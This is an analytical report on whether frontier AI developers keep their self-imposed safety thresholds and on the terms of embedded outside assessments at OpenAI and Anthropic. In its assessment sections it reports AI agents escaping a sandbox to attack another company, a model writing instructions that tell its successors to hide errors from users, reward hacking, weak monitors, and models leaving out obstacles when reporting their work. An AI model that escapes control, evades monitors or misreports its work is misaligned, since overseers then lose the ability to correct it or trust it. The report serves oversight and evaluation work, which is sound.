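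Researchers using Vaccaro's template give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rule for excluding replies and the statistical test. Much of this resembles Heron's page. The main addition is a history of the pilot work, including how many prompts and models the researchers tried before registering. Anyone who plans to test several models or wordings has to list them all in advance and report every result. Researchers may change the design during the study if they registered the rule for doing so, for example that they will switch to harder questions when a model gets over 90% right.

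Some economists have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is why it is needed, because expense used to limit how much people could search. Published code lets anyone rerun the final version of an experiment, but it doesn't record the settings that the researchers tried and dropped, so it can't replace registration, although some have suggested that it is enough.

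The most serious difficulty is that researchers can search first and register afterwards. The template requires them to declare that they have not begun collecting data, but Vaccaro admits that this guarantees nothing. If researchers lied about their earlier pilots, the lie would be hard to disprove. The proposal therefore relies on trusting developers where they have the most reason to abuse that trust.

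Safety testers don't have to rely on a declaration, because somebody controls access to the model. If an outside assessor receives the final checkpoint only after both sides have signed the page, any searching the assessor did earlier must have used a different version. The developer has had the model all along, so the assessor can draw the test prompts at random from a large pool after the signing. The developer may have practised on the pool, but it can't have chosen the prompts on which its model does well.

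## Have AI companies kept to the thresholds they set themselves?

The largest AI developers wrote rules for dangerous models before any law required them to. As far as outsiders can tell, they have mostly followed the version in force at the time. But they have often rewritten the rules, sometimes shortly before a model would have tested them, and the newer versions tend to leave more to the company's judgement.

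Most of these rules are if-then commitments. If a model reaches capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. One attraction is that people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what to do if it arrives. By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write one.

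Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment concerns a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire is the model being able to advise a malicious person so well that the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep a copy, which in practice means pausing development when warning signs appear.

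A developer that releases a model without these safeguards is in effect making an absence claim, that the model is below the tripwire. The example doesn't yet contain a falsification criterion for that claim, because somebody still has to decide what counts as a "substantial chance" and which test would measure it. Karnofsky says the commitment works only if someone makes it concrete in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have found it hard to make such commitments concrete.

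### One threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. One threshold covered what a model could do without human help. Anthropic later replaced it with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it has been revising ever since. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the company's update page list the main revisions.

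| Version | What the threshold describes | How Anthropic would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A model that can copy itself, adapt and survive on its own | Tests specified beforehand, at the level of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Systems that can "significantly advance AI development" | A written case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
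| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating "entry-level AI research work", and "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | The same kind of written case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Analysis in a Risk Report every three to six months |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or "double the rate of progress" | The same kind of analysis |

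Anthropic's 2023 rules were precise enough for the company to tell when it had broken them. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the deadline set by the rules. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others that it considered better, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and failed in one area to establish the promised safety margin between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created little danger, which seems right.

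That month's new version relaxed several rules. The autonomy threshold became a "checkpoint", so a model that reached it would get more testing instead of automatically needing stronger safeguards. Anthropic had come to believe that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to justify those safeguards. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, on the grounds that such tests can miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too fast for the board to approve each one. Outsiders could no longer know beforehand which result would put a model over a threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one.

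On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had found Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the lower of the two research levels. But it said that confidently ruling out that the model had reached that level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To its credit, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is close to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the level.

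Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The version now in force has no threshold for entry-level research work. A separate entry for models that could sabotage the company they work in covers part of what the old threshold did. But the research threshold is now much higher. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

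Anthropic has needed two further revisions to define "doubled." It means as much progress in one year as the old trend would give in two. If computing power and algorithms together used to improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year. In April 2026 the company clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it also excluded the case where the pace of progress would have halved this year without AI's help, but AI kept it level. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway one. This position is coherent, but it excludes a case that some readers of the earlier wording would have counted.

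### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Claude led none of Anthropic's model research in February 2026 and 26% of it by August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That is well short of replacing staff, so the argument has been about the pace of progress.

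METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. The review agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed.

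An estimate of 2 with a range from 1.3 to 3 doesn't establish whether the true figure is above 2, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Between 2024 and early 2026, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold, which this estimate would not have supported. Under the current wording, a model meets the threshold if Anthropic determines that it does, so a model with an inconclusive result is treated as below the threshold.

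Anthropic then changed its answer within days, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. On 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading. Anthropic's policy allows it to count expected as well as observed progress. In an earlier filing, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company admitted that it had not always recognised past accelerations straight away.

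Crossing the threshold now requires much less than a pause. Anthropic plans stronger security, thorough logging of its AI development work and regular alignment tests, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. It promises to delay development only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation people worry about most, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

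### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels of risk. As Karnofsky summarises it, the company could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with two capability levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

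In this revision, OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion, so a model's persuasion score could no longer delay its release under the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

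The thresholds that remain aren't comparable between companies either. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. An AI that tripled the pace of progress without being a superhuman researcher would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

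The 2025 revision also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions: the company must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders can check whether it happened, while OpenAI itself judges the other three conditions.

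Google DeepMind's framework had a similar but looser clause, at least in its February 2025 version. It said that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy has much the same effect, because it promises delays only when competitors are far behind or careful. For all three companies, then, the consequences of a result that crosses a threshold may depend on what others have released.

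OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming model Astra, and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. The largest planned training run was still on hold, but some work on Astra had continued under the stricter requirements.

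On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack that took over the host computer. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards now reduced the risk enough, and began releasing the model two days later, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group.

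Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends again on the burden of proof. If "halt further development" applies only once the company has concluded that a model is Critical, OpenAI kept the rule, because its safeguards were ready by then. If it applies as soon as the company can't rule Critical out, all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August, and it didn't. OpenAI does deserve credit for its verdict on capability, because a less careful developer might have used Irregular's finding that Astra failed against fully hardened targets to justify calling the model merely High.

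The weaker part is the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (tricks to get round refusals), a large improvement on the 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the announcement gives no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would have stopped the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in the newsletter ailabwatch in 2025, predicted this problem. It called the new framework clearer than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how much assurance was enough, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

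### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and reporting its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, even though users were threatening to switch to Anthropic's models.

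The topics covered by the bar were public beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on whether the previous model respected warnings and restrictions, whether it deceived users about its coding work, and how it behaved when its search tool was broken. OpenAI had also announced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that models must pass before employees use them. On 22 September, it updated the alignment tests in the card and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, so shortly before the company gave up on the new model, readers could see how the previous one had scored.

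The pass mark for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was not public. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model had regressed. OpenAI may well have chosen a threshold before the tests, but without seeing it, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied a fixed standard or decided what was unacceptable after seeing the results.

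OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra in November, makes the standard harder to guess. According to its system card, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. So unless OpenAI changed the standard between the two decisions, it can't simply have been that a new model must report its work at least as honestly as the last one. Perhaps the decline was smaller this time, or OpenAI weighed it against gains elsewhere.

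OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which crossed the highest capability threshold the company has published, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of a standard with no published pass mark. Both decisions may have been right, but neither could have been predicted from the written threshold. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises the cancellation but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, because the financial incentives to release are strong and competitors may be less careful.

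### Is a revised threshold a broken promise?

The charge against the companies is that a threshold forbids nothing if the developer can redraw it whenever a model gets near it. Popper listed redefining a term after a bad result as one of the ways people rescue a theory from refutation. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions in under three years, which gives the company many chances to do this.

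Karnofsky argues that early commitments should be vague and that companies should revise them often. Nobody knew in 2023 how to measure these dangers, and the abilities of AI models change quickly and unpredictably. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, one purpose of voluntary commitments is "prototyping, battle-testing" a framework that regulators might later adopt. Companies can't do that if they aren't allowed to change the framework. Sensible companies would also promise very little if they had to keep every early promise forever.

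In Anthropic's first year under its own rules, testing every three months turned out to be a mistake, because teams spent time on frequent tests that they could have spent improving the methods. The original autonomy threshold was also apparently set too low. Anthropic could hardly have learned either thing without trying the rules, and calling every such change a retreat amounts to asking companies to keep bad rules.

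But Karnofsky presents early commitments as steps towards a robust, enforceable system, so they should become firmer as the companies learn. Anthropic's definition of its research threshold has become more exact, but its other commitments have become less firm. The company began with specified tests and a promise to pause, and it now has general arguments and a promise to pause in some circumstances. Anthropic still hopes that its recommendations will become more specific over time.

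The defence also covers changes to the "if" much better than changes to the "then". Experience with testing can show that a threshold was in the wrong place, but not that a developer should go ahead without the safeguards it once thought necessary. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise because of competition. It argued that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. That could be true, but it is a different argument from Karnofsky's, and Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is some evidence that a company can manage a short pause. OpenAI held back work on Astra days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

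### Telling a revision from a retreat

Outsiders can check when a company made a change, but not its motives. A revision is most credible if nobody yet knows how the next model will score. By that standard, the February 2026 rewrite looks bad, because it came two weeks after Anthropic said it could barely rule out that a model had reached the old threshold. The 8 July revision came a week before the date of the models that METR thinks may have crossed the relevant threshold. But suspicious timing can be harmless, as when Anthropic extended its testing interval just after missing it by three days.

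Companies could remove most of the doubt by applying a new threshold only to models whose training begins after they adopt it. Under that rule, Anthropic would have judged its July models by the April wording. If the old wording was seriously flawed, the company could say so and publish its verdict under both versions.

It also matters who approved the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two people make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. So the people a threshold is supposed to restrain also draft its replacement. Board approval is a real check, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success. A revision would be easier to trust if someone with nothing to gain from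 a release had agreed to it, or had at least been free to object publicly, as METR did over whether the threshold had been crossed.

Finally, the company should go on reporting the old result. Anthropic is fairly good at preserving old wording. It keeps past versions of the policy online, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves former goals in full. It shows that the company promised in February 2026 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks by January 2027, how it meant to judge success, and that it declared the goal complete in October. Readers also need to know how the new model does under the old wording, just as METR's two estimates for GPT-5.4, with and without reward hacking, let them see what the correction had changed. OpenAI did something similar when it ran GPT-6 Astra on its updated alignment tests. Running each new model on the old tests as well would show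 whether a better score came from the model or from the test.

Anthropic's October 2024 change to its autonomy threshold does reasonably well on these checks. Anthropic explained why the old level was too low, added a new threshold for AI research at the same time, and kept the old level as a trigger for more testing. The February 2026 rewrite does worse, because it removed a level that models were about to reach and weakened the promise attached to it. Anthropic says it will try not to make a Roadmap goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. That would be a good standard for threshold changes too, but Anthropic applies it only to its Roadmap goals.

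## What do developers and outside assessors agree before an assessment begins?

Outsiders know that METR disagrees with Anthropic about its research threshold only because Anthropic let METR see private data and publish its conclusions. Developers and assessors have to agree on what an assessor may see and publish before the work starts. The agreements they have announced so far cover these terms in some detail, but include very little about which findings would show a claim to be false.

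The main example is a set of agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. OpenAI also presents them as part of its commitments under a White House accord. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside assessors the kind of access employees have.

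*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Until recently, assessors mostly tested a nearly finished model from outside. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

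Some earlier verdicts were also hard to refute. On 9 July, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming" than the comparison models. (A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.) That verdict would be true even if all the models schemed equally often. The claims Apollo will assess inside OpenAI don't depend on a comparison, so they are riskier for OpenAI to make.

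### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, which Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. In that paper, Apollo argued that developers need to be able to make four claims to continue safely. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes nearly the same four.

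| Claim | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | On the same tasks, attempts that got round a control earned more reward than attempts that didn't | OpenAI, in its training records |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | A model subverts a control in a test without being told to, and does so again when testers repeat it | Apollo can produce it, using models that OpenAI supplies |
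| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | One documented attempt | OpenAI, in its logs and monitoring records |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model subverts a control and its recorded reasoning gives no sign of it | OpenAI has the records; Apollo can also run tests |

The middle column shows only what the wording of each claim implies. Neither the terms Mowshowitz quotes nor those described in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* include a result that would refute any of the four claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design based on "verifying or falsifying" developers' claims, so the two sides may have settled more in private, but outsiders can't hold anyone to criteria they haven't seen.

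The claim about training needs a threshold. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a coding task and switches off a logging tool in 20 of them. If those 20 score 0.9 on average and the others 0.6, training has clearly rewarded subversion. If the 20 average 0.5 but one of them gets full marks, a critic could cite that one as evidence that training rewarded subversion, while OpenAI could cite the average as evidence that it didn't. UA.News reports that OpenAI will share the results of training runs with Apollo, along with the rewards and the available reasoning, which would give Apollo the data to calculate either figure.

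The parties also need to define subversion more precisely, as a real case shows. OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. This looks like subversion because the model was trying to influence its successors. But it was hiding things from users, and Apollo's definition concerns the developer's control. The case might not count anyway, because Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods.

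Similarly, the claim about internal use could already be false if it has no start date, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a sandbox, which is a control mechanism. OpenAI could reply that the agents were in a test rather than in ordinary internal use, or that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark and did not intend to act against their developer. Both replies rest on reasonable readings of the claim. But if OpenAI first offered them after Apollo had found a new case, they would look very much like what Popper described as rescuing a theory by changing a definition.

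Apollo and OpenAI could avoid this argument with wording such as "Between 1 December and 31 March, neither of these two models made an unrequested attempt to disable, evade or mislead a monitor, sandbox or access control, in testing or in use. One attempt refutes the claim if two of three named reviewers find it in the logs, whether or not it succeeded and whatever the model's motive." This wording excludes motive because motives are the easiest thing to dispute.

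Apollo could establish that claim from the logs alone only by reading all of them. If it checked 3,000 sessions at random and found no attempts, it could rule out only rates above about 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. Apollo will therefore have to rely partly on OpenAI's monitors, and how much a lack of alerts shows depends on how well those monitors work. Monitors that catch half of all attempts will miss two in a row a quarter of the time, while monitors that catch 95% will do so once in 400.

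The monitors may not be reliable. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI may have fixed them since, but Apollo should still test the monitors before it treats a lack of alerts as reassuring. It should also read some sessions that no monitor flagged, because the access that OpenAI lists for the first stage includes "flagged behaviors", which leaves out whatever the monitors missed.

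Small changes in wording between Apollo's October version and OpenAI's November version also affect what would count as a refutation. Apollo wrote that strong tests should "suggest" the model has no propensity for subversion, which one bad run might not contradict. OpenAI's version is that tests do not elicit subversion, so one bad run would refute it. But OpenAI's claim about reasoning is harder to refute than Apollo's, because it changed "would be detected" to "detectable". If a model wrote out a plan to evade its monitor and nobody noticed, Apollo's claim would be false, but OpenAI could still say the plan was detectable.

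### Should assessors start from claims at all?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of verifying claims is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would have assessors work as scientists do, forming their own hypotheses and looking for evidence in whatever ways they can, and then publish enough of it for outsiders to reach their own conclusions.

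The difficulty of defining "subversion" and "incentivise" supports Cotra's point. An assessor who had to start with a finished list of claims might also miss a danger that nobody had thought to list. But an open investigation makes it easier for a developer to avoid admitting that it was wrong. If METR finds something alarming and OpenAI never claimed otherwise, OpenAI can acknowledge the finding and carry on as before. The obvious solution is to do both in turn: assessors first investigate how models misbehave, and the developer then has to say which of those behaviours its next model won't show.

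METR's assessment at OpenAI is closer to Cotra's approach. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from the run's checkpoints and from its training, test and monitoring records. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. Its findings could refute a claim that OpenAI's tests and monitors catch the important failures in that run, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't make that claim.

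METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had proposed a broader assessment with three parts. The first, on alignment, covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second, on control, covers whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without getting caught. The third measures how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

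OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's alignment proposal, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment. The main omission is the company-wide study of incidents. If an agent from a smaller training run attacked another company next month, METR would have no automatic right to investigate under this agreement. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of monitoring, which could cover some of the control part, but they haven't settled its scope. The agreement doesn't appear to cover the speed of research.

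Limiting the assessment to a single training run gives METR a well-defined set of records, which it can sample properly to estimate how common a behaviour was. In a broad survey of incidents, METR would depend on what OpenAI's staff had noticed and written down. The agreed assessment is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody uses a good result from one run to vouch for the whole company.

Transluce, by contrast, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI uses after a model's main training. A finding that the tests are poor would weaken every claim that rests on them, but it wouldn't show that any model is dangerous. OpenAI and Transluce also plan an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect release decisions.

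Goodfire's researchers will study the internal workings of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make models safer, but Goodfire has no stated claim to test and so can't refute one.

### Getting a refutation published

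OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee isn't on the list, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who remembers seeing an agent switch off its monitor, and wants to tell Apollo, may then say nothing for fear of annoying the company.

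If the conversation does take place, Apollo can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo might be able to establish it from the logs, if they belong to a model and period that the agreement covers. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A rule like this has a decent reason behind it, since engineers can misremember and a formal statement commits the company to something. But even when an engineer's account is true, Apollo could end up reporting only that it couldn't establish what happened. The claim would then stand because nobody had refuted it. Apollo and OpenAI could prevent this by agreeing that the claim counts as unsupported whenever OpenAI refuses to attest to a relevant fact.

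OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work. This is a good rule but hard to apply, because the best evidence that training rewarded subversion would be detailed training records, which OpenAI would want to keep secret whatever they showed. It would help to agree beforehand on a few facts that nobody can redact, such as whether each claim failed, for which model, and in how many cases.

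Publication will probably be delayed too. OpenAI's September principles, as Constantin reports, give developers time to fix what an assessor finds before it is published. This makes sense when the assessor has found a way round a safeguard, because publishing early would help attackers. But by the time the report comes out, the developer may be able to say truthfully that the safeguard works. The report should therefore state that the claim was false when the assessor tested it and, if anyone knows, how long it had been false. OpenAI can't repair its claim about internal use this way, because a fix doesn't undo an attempt that a model has already made.

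Transluce faces a stricter limit than any of these. It can't publish results about internal-only models, so if it finds that OpenAI's tests fail on an unreleased model, the public may not hear about it.

These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. Assessors can also hold back without anyone telling them to. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a METR pilot that covered several companies, admits that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, but wants clearer standards for what developers must disclose to the assessor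 and the public.

Charnock and colleagues recommend more generous terms than OpenAI's. Assessors would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and developers would have to explain any refusal to provide information. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Assessors would keep editorial control, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

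Charnock and colleagues want developers and assessors to agree in advance on access, security, the assessor's independence and legal protections. Their list doesn't include the results that would refute a claim, perhaps because they are mostly thinking about investigations, where nobody knows yet what there is to find. The omission is serious for an assessment built around four claims.

### Is this the access that OpenAI promised?

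Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements fall well short of this. By Von Arx's reading, only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees, and none can read internal Slack messages. Von Arx worries that without employees to tell them, assessors won't learn what they have missed.

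Three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and whom OpenAI had recently fired, made similar criticisms. Mowshowitz quotes them as saying that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing assessors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni recalls asking colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

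According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the firing was justified, but expects it to make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors. If so, an approved list of staff could be less useful than it looks, because the people on it may choose their words carefully.

Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI had seemed to want this, since its September principles ask assessors to examine whether teams followed the conditions of a safety case. A safety case can fail even if all its claims about the model are true, for instance if it assumes that staff review every alert within a day and they don't. Transluce's follow-up might look at part of this, but it hasn't begun.

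OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, describes the access as deep and says it includes some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

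An assessor who can query unreleased checkpoints and read the rewards from training can test things that no outsider could a year ago. Mowshowitz and other critics accept that the projects are worthwhile as a first step. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can offer more.

### Anthropic's assessors

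Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. It can't block METR's reports and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

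METR is so far the only assessor with these terms. Anthropic sorts its assessors into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Readers who learn that outsiders reviewed a claim therefore need to know which tier the reviewers were in. If an assessor in the lowest tier publishes nothing, it may have found nothing, or Anthropic may have refused permission.

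Who pays the assessor also matters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded assessor Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. That leaves METR freer to deliver bad news than a firm with a partnership to protect, but it still depends on developers for access.

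METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an assessor can disagree with a developer without declaring its claim false. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

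METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Its verdict was that the claim was probably true but that Anthropic had failed to show it, which an agreement that allowed only "true" or "false" could not have recorded well. If Anthropic bears the burden of proof, that verdict counts as a failure. Anthropic could have avoided some of the criticism by agreeing with METR beforehand on the survey questions, the sample size and how to treat missing answers.

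The next review, in October, was lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic behaved well here, but a right of veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers see only the ones the company didn't veto.

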